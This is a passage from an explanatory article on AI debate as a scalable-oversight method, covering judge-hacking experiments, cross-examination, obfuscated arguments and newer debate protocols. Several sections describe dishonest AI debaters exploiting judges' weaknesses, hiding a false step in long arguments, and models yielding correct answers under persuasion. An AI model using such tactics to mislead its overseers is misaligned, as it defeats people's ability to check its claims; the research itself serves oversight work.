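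where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Liu and colleagues estimated Δ at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even contest, a side would win about 59 per cent of the time if it used such a style and 41 per cent if its opponent did.

The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The study is therefore evidence that these styles work as a group, but it can't show which ones work.

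The researchers also tested each altered debate on six LLM judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the style and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of jargon or length in a typical argument. Some selection is realistic in a model of judge hacking, because a debater in training also keeps whatever works. But the study doesn't show that training would lead debaters to these styles, since Liu and colleagues told the LLMs to use them.

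Some participants seemed able to resist the style. The 88 who correctly identified which side used it chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be readier to call it biased. Among participants who gave explanations, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. This might be because physical evidence is easier to check, or because the more careful readers noticed it.

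Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, each story used only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done worse on the second pair because those stories were harder.

Debate can still help people on balance. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser. Part of that rise may be luck, since the judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debaters were told to argue for their side, but were not trained in what persuades people.

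Training debaters directly on human verdicts would be very expensive. One run by Wells and colleagues used about 51,000 debates. At the 15 minutes that Liu and colleagues expected each participant to need, people would take nearly 13,000 hours to judge them. Companies that train models by debate will therefore probably use LLMs for most of the judging, and the debaters will learn the weaknesses of LLMs. How well they could then mislead people depends on how many of those weaknesses people share. The Brown debates suggest that people share some, since arguments that had moved LLM judges also moved people. But no participant saw the debates that had failed the screening, and those might have moved people just as much.

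## Cross-examination: testing a position by questioning it

In the detective-story debates, each side chose what to tell the reader, but under cross-examination a speaker has to answer questions someone else chooses.

Suppose the second engineer tells the council that he measured the cracks himself and found them shallow. His opponent asks when he did this and how he reached the girders. He says he measured them from a boat on 3 March. Later she asks whether he looked at the gravel under the piers, and he says he couldn't, because the river was too high for boats all that week. The council members can all see that these two answers contradict each other, even though none of them can judge the depth of a fatigue crack.

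Each answer commits the speaker to a detail that the judge can compare with the others. She doesn't need to know the truth to do this, because if two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. A liar has to work to make the details consistent, because they don't come from a real event. The task gets harder with each answer, since ten details form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and twenty form 190.

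Suppose that under questioning 40 per cent of false accounts turn out to contain a contradiction, and so do 5 per cent of true ones, because honest people also muddle their dates. If the council starts at even odds, a contradiction lowers the chance that the account is true to 11 per cent (5 to 40), while the absence of one raises it only to 61 per cent (95 to 60). A contradiction is therefore much stronger evidence against the speaker than consistency is for him. A speaker whose account is false may stay consistent because he prepared well, or because he sincerely believes his mistaken picture of the bridge.

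Even a contradiction doesn't settle the question, because an engineer who never went near the river may still be right about the cracks. And if a skilful questioner can produce contradictions in true accounts as often as in false ones, the council learns nothing from hearing them.

### Wigmore and Langbein

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore wrote in 1904 that cross-examination was "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He argued that a lawyer who calls a witness will bring out only what helps his own client, so the other side has to draw out the rest. He admitted that a skilful lawyer can make the truth look like falsehood, but thought the method well worth the risk.

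Courts have relied on his view. In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), the US Supreme Court declined to require a separate hearing every time a defendant challenges an eyewitness identification, partly because the defendant's lawyer can cross-examine the witness in front of the jury.

The legal historian John Langbein is much more sceptical. He points out that lawyers want to win, so a lawyer with a guilty client will use the same techniques on a truthful witness as on a liar. Rich clients can also buy better questioning. Langbein prefers the German civil courts, where the judge asks most of the questions and lawyers have little contact with witnesses beforehand. American lawyers prepare their witnesses for trial, and cross-examination is then needed to undo some of the damage to their testimony.

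But his own research on English trials gives Wigmore some support. In the 1730s judges began to let defence lawyers cross-examine witnesses, partly because large rewards for convicting robbers had tempted people to accuse the innocent. The two scholars differ mainly over whether questioning exposes false testimony more than it damages true testimony, which psychologists can test.

### Witnesses who take back true answers

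Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom*, review the experiments on children. In 2003, Zajac and Hayne published the first of these to imitate courtroom questioning closely. Children aged five and six went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them what had happened, then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a recording of this interview, then a questioner tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, she might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that somebody must have told him to say so. Most of these challenges came from court transcripts.

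Under this questioning, 85 per cent of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one, so a listener could not tell from a change whether the first answer had been right. The children's final answers were no more accurate than guesses, even among those who had got everything right in the first interview.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better. They changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, but still changed 43 per cent of the correct ones.

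Children's accuracy can fall just because they are interviewed twice. O'Neill and Zajac tested for this in 2012 by asking some children the original questions again and cross-examining others. Accuracy fell in both groups, but several times further after cross-examination. In another experiment, a new interviewer asked the children the original questions a week after cross-examination, and their accuracy recovered. They had apparently still remembered the events but given in to the cross-examiner.

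*The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* tests Wigmore's claim more directly, because adults had coached some of the children to lie, either by reporting a misdeed they hadn't seen or by denying one they had. These children told the truth more often under cross-examination than when they were simply asked the same questions again. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to take back true accusations. So both scholars were partly right, and whether a retraction is likely to be true depends on how common coaching is.

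Adults change their answers under cross-examination too. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them with instructions to change their minds on four points. Nearly three quarters changed their answers on at least one point, and overall accuracy fell by 26 per cent.

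A larger experiment at the University of Warwick tested the types of question separately. After watching a mock crime, 151 people answered 20 questions about it. A few days later they answered again, with most of the questions reworded in ways typical of cross-examination. The harm came mainly from negatives such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?" People took almost 14 seconds to answer these double negatives, compared with under 8 for a simple question, and some probably remembered the lockers but misunderstood the wording. Leading questions did no detectable harm, perhaps because they made people suspicious. But the participants were typing their answers at home, not facing a barrister.

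The witnesses changed 53 per cent of their wrong answers and 32 per cent of their correct ones. A change was therefore evidence that the first answer had been wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. But most first answers had been correct, so a juror who assumed that every changed answer had been wrong at first would have been mistaken about 724 of the 1,093 changes (66 per cent).

Cross-examination might still help the judge even if it makes witnesses less accurate, since she might learn something from how they respond. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested this on 128 people who watched the testimony of accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses. After picking out a suspect, some witnesses had been told that they had chosen correctly. Such feedback tends to make mistaken witnesses sound as sure as accurate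 ones. Under cross-examination, most witnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced their recollections. Yet people who saw the cross-examination were no better than those who didn't at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, the task for which the Supreme Court had relied on it.

### Questioning an earlier copy

AI systems allow a form of cross-examination that no court can use. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020, after working on debate at OpenAI. Their team had people debate short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts (it doesn't). One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

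The dishonest debaters often escaped by using ambiguous words. Suppose a liar claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says there are three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If his opponent challenges the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct if "between" includes 5, but together they count 5 twice.

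An opponent can explain this trick in a sentence, but doing so was harder in the physics debates. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and its "displacement" could also mean several things. The judge didn't have time to read a definition of every term.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to let a debater question a copy of her opponent as it was at an earlier point in the debate:

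1. The liar makes his claim, and the system keeps a copy of him at that moment.
2. His opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy can't see the later exchange, so it doesn't know which answer will be convenient.
3. If the copy says no, she attacks the second count, which should be one. If it says yes, she attacks the addition, which counts 5 twice.
4. If several copies give different answers, she quotes them to the judge as a contradiction.

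Debaters question their opponents outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. Letting the judge ask questions added little in experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, but in cross-examination the questioner is an opponent who already knows where the argument is weak.

People can't be copied, so the team used a substitute. If a debater's answer to a question about an earlier round surprised his opponent, the team went back to that round, settled the answer and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and Christiano said the method seemed to help, but they gave no accuracy figures and had tried it mostly among themselves.

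Cross-examination also has weaknesses. A hostile debater could ask something so obscure that two copies of an honest opponent answer differently, then present the difference as a lie. The double negatives had the same problem. Barnes and Christiano also worried about training, because a debater gains if its answers are hard for its opponent to predict but easy for its own copies to match, which is difficult when the opponent is also a copy. They suspected the game has no stable set of best strategies.

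### Why it helps to keep witnesses apart

In the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak, and the crowd sees that they are lying.

Computer scientists have worked out how much this kind of separation can add. Suppose a firm claims that it can cover a square floor, 2¹⁰⁰ tiles along each side, with ten kinds of tile so that the colours of touching edges always match. Nobody could read a plan of that size. If the judge asks one expert which tile goes in a certain square and then which goes next to it, the expert can name a second tile that matches the first without having a plan.

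Now suppose there are two experts in separate rooms. The judge asks one about a square and the other about its neighbour. Neither knows what the other was asked, so both need to answer from a complete plan. Sometimes she asks both about the same square to check that their plans match. If the floor is impossible, every plan has a mismatch somewhere, but the judge would almost never find it by asking about squares at random.

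In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved that last difficulty by making the experts answer from a coded version of the plan, in which any fault spreads so widely that random questions expose it. They proved that a fast judge with two isolated experts, or provers, can settle every problem in NEXP, the class of questions whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long, like the plan of the floor. With a single prover she can settle only the problems in PSPACE, which OpenAI identified in 2018 as the class that ordinary debate can settle. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, and computer scientists expect NEXP to be larger.

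Barnes and Christiano showed that letting debaters question the copies also raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Their judge doesn't need the coded plan, because a debater who knows where the mismatch is can ask the copies about those two tiles. Like the theorem for ordinary debate, this one assumes perfect players.

### When copies tell the same lie

Questioning witnesses separately also makes their agreement more informative. Suppose two inspectors claim to have examined the bridge together, and the council suspects that neither went. It asks each of them alone about five details, such as where they parked and who carried the ladder. If they are lying, and each picks at random from the same four plausible answers to each question, they match on one question with probability 1/4 and on all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

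Honest inspectors won't always match either. If they remember each detail the same way 95 per cent of the time, they agree on all five 77 per cent of the time. Complete agreement is then about 790 times as likely from honest inspectors as from dishonest ones.

The liars may not choose at random, though. In the table, all the liars share a favourite answer to each question and pick the other three equally often.

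| How often each liar gives the favourite answer | Match on one question | Match on all five | Likelihood ratio for honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (no favourite) | 25% | 0.1% | 790 |
| 70% | 52% | 3.8% | 20 |
| 97% | 94% | 74% | 1.05 |

Human liars can rehearse matching answers, but only to questions they expect. Copies of a language model can match without rehearsing, because they learned from the same text and are likely to produce the same details. If each copy always gives the answer that the model rates most probable, their answers to an identically worded question will match every time, whether or not they are true.

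This makes agreement between copies poor corroboration, but it doesn't defeat the method of Barnes and Christiano, who use copies to hold a debater to one answer. If all the copies give the same false detail, the opponent can still attack it, as long as she can find what is wrong with it.

### One language model questions another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, tried cross-examination on models that are now several generations old. One model answered a factual question, and a second, the examiner, asked it roughly six or seven further questions before judging the answer. The examiner was often the same model with different instructions. In one case, the first model named Hera as the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model said Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejected the original answer.

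ChatGPT got more than half of its answers wrong on questions about less well-known subjects. When it examined itself three times and took the majority verdict, it caught 84 per cent of the wrong answers, and 87 per cent of the answers it rejected were wrong. Asking the model whether it was sure caught 36 per cent of the wrong answers.

These figures imply that it accepted about 85 per cent of the correct answers and 16 per cent of the wrong ones. Survival therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 5, much better than the 1.6 in the example of the engineer and his boat. But ChatGPT had no reward for keeping up a false story. Many of the questions also just rephrased the original, so the method may have worked partly by giving a model that was guessing a chance to guess differently.

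Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80 per cent of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the model had backed it up with other false answers. In one, the false claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many it had, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron actually has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. The model's answers were consistent with each other because they all described a cube.

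Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned a set of false facts that support one another. If so, isolated copies of the model would probably draw on the same set. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the model could see its own earlier answers.

A model may also take back a true answer when questioned, as the children did. Most of the LLM judges that Wu pressed backed down, so a model's retraction may be weak evidence that its first answer was wrong.

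### Questions with a known chance of exposing a lie

In a September 2026 paper on human–LLM deliberation, Zhang and colleagues ask what must be true before a person can rely on a model's answers to her questions. They treat the exchange as an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a prover of unlimited ability. Their main condition is that a false claim must have a known minimum chance of failing each check, however the model replies.

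The organiser with the conference schedule can meet this condition, because she draws requirements at random and compares them with fixed records. She may still misread a record. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out properly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every pass. One failure ends the review. If she will tolerate a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false claim, she accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that her risk stays within 5 per cent even if the model adapts every reply to what she has asked so far.

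A true claim, however, has to pass every check. If an honest model always gives the judge what she needs, the chance that she accepts a true claim after n checks is at least cⁿ.

| Chance that a proper check exposes a false claim | Checks done properly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 98% | 60 | 30% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 50% | 98% | 5 | 90% |

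A long series of weak checks therefore works poorly for a tired person. She needs either stronger checks or ones so simple that she rarely gets them wrong. She also needs time for all of them, because the method rejects any claim that hasn't reached the threshold when she runs out of rounds.

Ordinary cross-examination questions don't count towards the score, because when the organiser follows up a suspicious entry, nobody can say in advance how likely her question is to expose a false schedule. Zhang and colleagues let her mix such questions with random checks, but only the random checks support the guarantee. If she picks a random requirement only half the time, she needs about twice as many passes. The council couldn't use the method for the engineer's fatigue calculation unless someone could state how likely each question was to expose a mistake.

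Zhang and colleagues also had one LLM question another about expert-level exam problems. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. No people took part, so the tests can't show how often a person would do such checks properly.

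## Decomposition: reducing a dispute to parts the judge can check

Cross-examination can catch a speaker who contradicts himself, but a false account may be consistent. Decomposition compares the account with the facts, one small piece at a time. The speaker breaks his claim into sub-claims that together would prove it. His opponent disputes one of them, the speaker breaks that one down further, and they continue until they reach a question the judge can answer herself.

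Suppose the second engineer claims that the bridge will carry its traffic for another ten years, and the first engineer disputes this.

| Claim in dispute | Sub-claims he offers | What she disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge will carry its traffic for ten years | The girders are sound. The piers will stand. Traffic will not get heavier. | The piers |
| The piers will stand | They reach 6 metres below the original river bed. They need 4 metres of gravel around them. The river has washed away less than 1 metre. | The gravel |
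| The river has washed away less than 1 metre | A diver found 0.6 metres missing in September. No flood since then has been high enough to move more. | The floods |
| No flood since September has been high enough | Gravel moves only when the water at the mill rises above 3 metres. It has not done so since September. | The water level |

The council can check the last claim. The clerk opens the mill's records and finds a reading of 3.4 metres on 14 January, so the second engineer loses.

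If every claim at the same level had split into the same number of parts, his case would have rested on 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 of these smallest claims. The council checked only one of them, but at each level it also had to confirm that the sub-claims, if true, would prove the claim above them. His opponent could have disputed that inference instead of a sub-claim.

The verdict shows that his argument contained a false statement, not that the bridge will fall. The flood may have been too short to move much gravel. But if he is right about the bridge, he should be able to find an argument with no false statements.

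The first engineer won because she knew about the January flood. If she had known only that the bridge was unsafe, she might have disputed the claim about the girders and lost. The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE likewise assumes that the opponent always knows which claim to dispute.

### Faults that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that neither its critic nor the judge can feasibly locate. Often the debater who made the argument can't locate it either.

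An argument might have 1,000 steps, one of them false. The critic knows that the conclusion is false, so she knows that there is a false step somewhere. If she challenges a step at random, she has one chance in 1,000 of finding it. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and finds for the liar.

The critic could tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake, even if the critic can't say where. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge can't easily tell the two cases apart by checking some steps herself. If she checks 100 steps and all are true, the likelihood ratio in favour of the argument is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, because an argument with one false step would pass nine times in ten. She has to check 500 steps to reach a ratio of 2 and 900 to reach 10, which is most of the work that the debate should have saved her.

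Such arguments are surprisingly easy to construct. A debater who wants to defend the false claim that the bridge is safe can pick a statement that nobody present can settle, and then make two claims:

1. The steel dates from before 1950.
2. If the steel dates from before 1950, the bridge is safe.

If both were true, the bridge would be safe, so one of them is false. Which one depends on the age of the steel. If the steel is older than 1950, the second claim is false, because the bridge isn't safe. If it is newer, the first claim is false, and logicians count the second as true because it applies only to older steel. The opponent can only guess which claim is false. The debater who made the claims can split each one in two again with a variant of the same trick, making four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims.

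Barnes and Christiano found the problem in their debates about physics puzzles, the same debates that led them to invent cross-examination. To stop dishonest debaters from being evasive, they had required debaters to list their sub-claims and then argue about one of them. Dishonest debaters could still defend wrong answers with trees of plausible claims in which the mistake was very hard to find. As far as the team could tell, someone could build such a tree for every puzzle it had studied. The honest explanations were often just as long, and a mistake in any step could undermine them too.

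Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier. The new finding was that people could do this in ordinary language, on questions unrelated to cryptography or formal logic. The evidence is informal, though, because the team hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the mistakes.

An honest expert may find an obfuscated argument suspicious. For example, she may have solved enough physics problems to sense that the approach is needlessly messy. But she can't easily pass that experience on to a judge, so it helps her little in the debate.

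We still know little about how often the problem would arise with AI debaters. Irving thinks the experiments on scalable oversight since the original proposal have been too underpowered to detect it, and he hopes to see more datasets designed to test for it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate when the argument is either short enough for the debaters to search all of it or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are false. Theorists have since worked on both cases.

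### Arguments short enough to search

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with arguments that the debaters can write out in full. In the simplest case, Alice writes down every step, Bob checks them all and points to a false one, and the judge examines that step. A computer can search 1,000 steps almost instantly, so hiding one false step among them no longer helps Alice.

If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, which is about 20 million when T is a million. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The researchers give the example of a long contract drafted by an AI system, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length. The method also works with judges who don't always give the same answer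 to the same question, and the researchers wrote the main theorem for that case in a form that a computer program can check.

The method makes two demanding assumptions. The debaters must be able to predict how people would judge each step, so that Bob can find the false one without asking anybody. People must also be able to check the argument by themselves, given enough time. A claim about the age of the steel doesn't meet the second assumption if no amount of thought or computing can settle it. The method also can't help if an AI system knows the answer only because it has seen many similar cases, and can't write down steps that lead to it.

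### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The same three researchers proposed a second protocol, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that Alice, the prover, offers sub-claims to support her answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Bob doesn't have to find the false step, and the rewards should ensure that Alice gains nothing by hiding it.

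This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long chain of necessary steps isn't stable. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If Bob gives each step a 99.99 per cent chance, the whole argument has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If he gives each step 99.9 per cent, that falls to 37 per cent. Hardly anyone can judge whether a step has a 99.99 or a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. The protocol then gives no answer, so it is safe to use on any question but useful only when the argument is stable. Irving also requires that Alice know how to answer the claims correctly.

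*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then dispute one of the sub-claims, or he can win by showing that a few mistakes would overturn Alice's conclusion.

In their example, Alice is an AI system that has done a piece of social science, and she has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Let there be 99 papers, and suppose Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, meet this test. If she is lying and there is no majority, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance of picking a false one, or slightly more than one in four.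 In fractions,

(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4

If he makes 17 random picks, he has a better than 99 per cent chance of exposing her.

Now suppose Alice names only 50 of the 99 papers. If one of these fails the test, only 49 are left, which is not a majority. If Bob picks one of the 50 at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper, and he can be certain only if he checks all 50. Under the new rules he doesn't have to check them all, because he can object that Alice's claim is too sensitive.

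The same objection defeats the obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps, since a single false step ruins it. It also defeats an honest Alice if exactly 50 papers support her and she has no sturdier argument. Li and colleagues think this is a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if one judgement is wrong. That seems right for a survey of published papers. The restriction suits contracts less well, because a single comma can change a contract's meaning.

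### What the search costs

Li and colleagues measure how sensitive an argument is with a number ρ, called its fractional block sensitivity. Bob chooses how likely he is to check each sub-claim, and 1/ρ is the best chance of catching a lie that he can guarantee:

1/ρ = max over p, min over B, of Σ pᵢ (for i in B)

Here pᵢ is the chance that Bob checks sub-claim i, and B is any set of sub-claims that would overturn Alice's conclusion if she were wrong about all of them. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4. For 50 papers out of 99 it is 50, and for a chain of 1,000 necessary steps it is 1,000.

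If the judge can't check whether a paper is correct, Alice has to break that claim down too. At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of going from a false claim to a false sub-claim, so after d levels he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim small enough for the judge to check. In the table, every claim has 99 sub-claims and ρ is 4.

| Levels | Bob's chance in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance | Smallest claims in the full argument |
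| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 | 9.5 billion |

With five levels, Bob's chance in a single debate is about as low as it was against the obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps. But the five-level argument is more than nine million times as large, so holding 4,714 debates takes far less work than reading it.

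Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask what a person would say about a claim but know nothing else about how people reach their answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements to have a reasonable chance of finding a false sub-claim, and this holds for each individual problem, not just the hardest ones. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate made the same black-box assumption, so theorists who want to extend debate to more problems will have to drop it. They might, for example, use regularities in how people judge related claims.

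The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It ensures honesty on each question, whereas prover-estimator debate ensures it only on average, so a debater could tell the truth about 99 questions in 100 and still lie whenever the question was about a bridge. The new protocol also makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can beat a dishonest Alice, but the strategy he needs may depend in a complicated way on hers. Li and colleagues expect that difference to make training more stable.

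### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how much of a debate the judge has to look at, rather than how much work the debaters have to do.

Suppose the disputed answer comes from a long calculation made up of simple yes-or-no operations, each of which combines two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob named, then looks up Alice's result for it and the two results that went into it. Naming one of s operations takes log₂ s bits (yes-or-no digits), so the judge reads at most

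log₂ s + 3

bits. For a calculation with a million operations this is 23 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of text. For a billion operations it is 33.

The same trick can shorten the judge's own work. If reaching a verdict would take a long calculation, Alice writes that out too, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. She can't do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, she has to read at least log₂ n bits.

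But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the wrong operation, even in an obfuscated argument. The result also measures how many bits the judge reads without measuring the effort each one takes, and a person might need an afternoon to make a yes-or-no judgement about a single paper. And when a judge reads only 23 bits, getting one of them wrong can reverse the verdict.

### When the judge gets the last question wrong

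These theories all treat a person's answers to the smallest questions as the standard of correctness. They show that a short debate can reach the same answer as a far longer process of human judgement would. If people systematically misjudge the small questions, the debate will reproduce their mistakes.

In 2025 UK AISI examined how much depends on this when it sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses a system to do research on AI. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then wipes the data centre. The sketch relies on four claims:

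1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. In this setting, so few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on what UK AISI calls "good human input". During training, an AI model stands in for the human judge. The judgements of the people it imitates must not be systematically too far from the truth, and the model's judgements must not be too far from theirs. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out over the course of training, so it worries only about systematic ones.

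Even an argument as robust as the survey of 99 papers protects the judge only against random errors. If she examined every paper and misjudged one in a hundred at random, she would almost never make the 17 mistakes needed to turn 49 supporting papers into 66. But if 20 of the papers use the same faulty statistical method and she trusts it, she will misjudge all 20.

UK AISI suggests measuring the judges' errors in trial debates. Without an answer key, researchers can only check whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable and look for known biases, so they will miss biases that nobody has thought of. UK AISI also doesn't know how much systematic error would be acceptable.

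A judge can answer every small question correctly and still approve a false conclusion if a debater changes the meaning of a word between sub-claims, as the liar did when he counted primes. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate can't. UK AISI hopes somebody will combine the two.

UK AISI admits that its argument isn't very strong with current techniques, and expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. It is tentatively optimistic that people will judge better if they have the right tools, developers choose the judges well, and debaters are allowed to block questions people are likely to be biased about.

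Others doubt that anyone will manage the larger task this belongs to. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, which means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people are safe, is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. No theorem about debate can settle their disagreement, because somebody still has to find out where people's judgement fails and correct it. If Yudkowsky is right about the institutions, even a flawless debate protocol may pass on the judge's errors.

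### Letting the contestants resolve the dispute

Few experiments have tested judging disputes in parts. One is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the July 2026 study in which the weakest judge did better when two models cooperated than when they debated. The cooperating models, acting as consultants, started with different answers. In each of up to five turns, they looked for the crux, the particular premise or inference that divided them, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer to the end.

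The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two consultants had been right. The judges were much weaker than either consultant. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Consultants argue separately and never reply | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always take the better consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

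In every case one of the two consultants' answers was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 per cent, and debate did no better. Disagreement resolution did clearly better, but the judges contributed little to it. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the one judge with reported figures then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1 per cent score therefore mostly measures how often the consultants talked each other into the right answer. A judge who knew which consultant was better could have scored slightly higher by always trusting it.

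Results also varied between the two pairs of consultants. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6 per cent accuracy by resolving their disagreements, which was higher than either reached alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 56.5 per cent, less than when they argued separately. GPT-4o was too easily persuaded. It changed its answer 86 per cent of the time, and in 36 per cent of all cases it switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

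The researchers assume that the consultants are honest, but people proposed debate largely because consultants might be dishonest. A dishonest consultant could refuse to give way and try to persuade the honest one. We also can't learn from the study whether a judge finds a dispute easier to check once somebody has isolated the crux, because these judges hardly checked anything.

### The same part, alone and in company

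Theories of decomposition assume that a judge's answer to a small question doesn't depend on how the question reached her. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with LLM judges in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026).

They took 57 rules from a simplified version of the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, and 500 conversations between people and AI systems. Six LLM judges decided whether the AI system had broken any of the rules. Each judge did this once with all the rules in front of it, and once by considering each rule separately. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should agree:

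verdict on the set = max (verdicts on the separate rules)

where 1 means "broken", 0 means "not broken" and ½ means "unsure".

In one conversation, a parent asked whether it was safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The AI system replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against only the rule on giving regulated advice, but found none when it considered all 57 rules.

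With two rules, the methods disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57, they disagreed on 40 to 80 per cent. Some of this increase arises because more rules give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly found a violation 2 per cent of the time when it saw a rule alone, and these errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm over 57 rules in 68 per cent of conversations. But the judges also assessed individual rules differently when they saw the whole set. Depending on the judge, 65 to 79 per cent of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards leniency.

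When the judges had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the verdicts on the rules. Their reading of the individual rules had changed, so the problem wasn't just in how they combined their verdicts.

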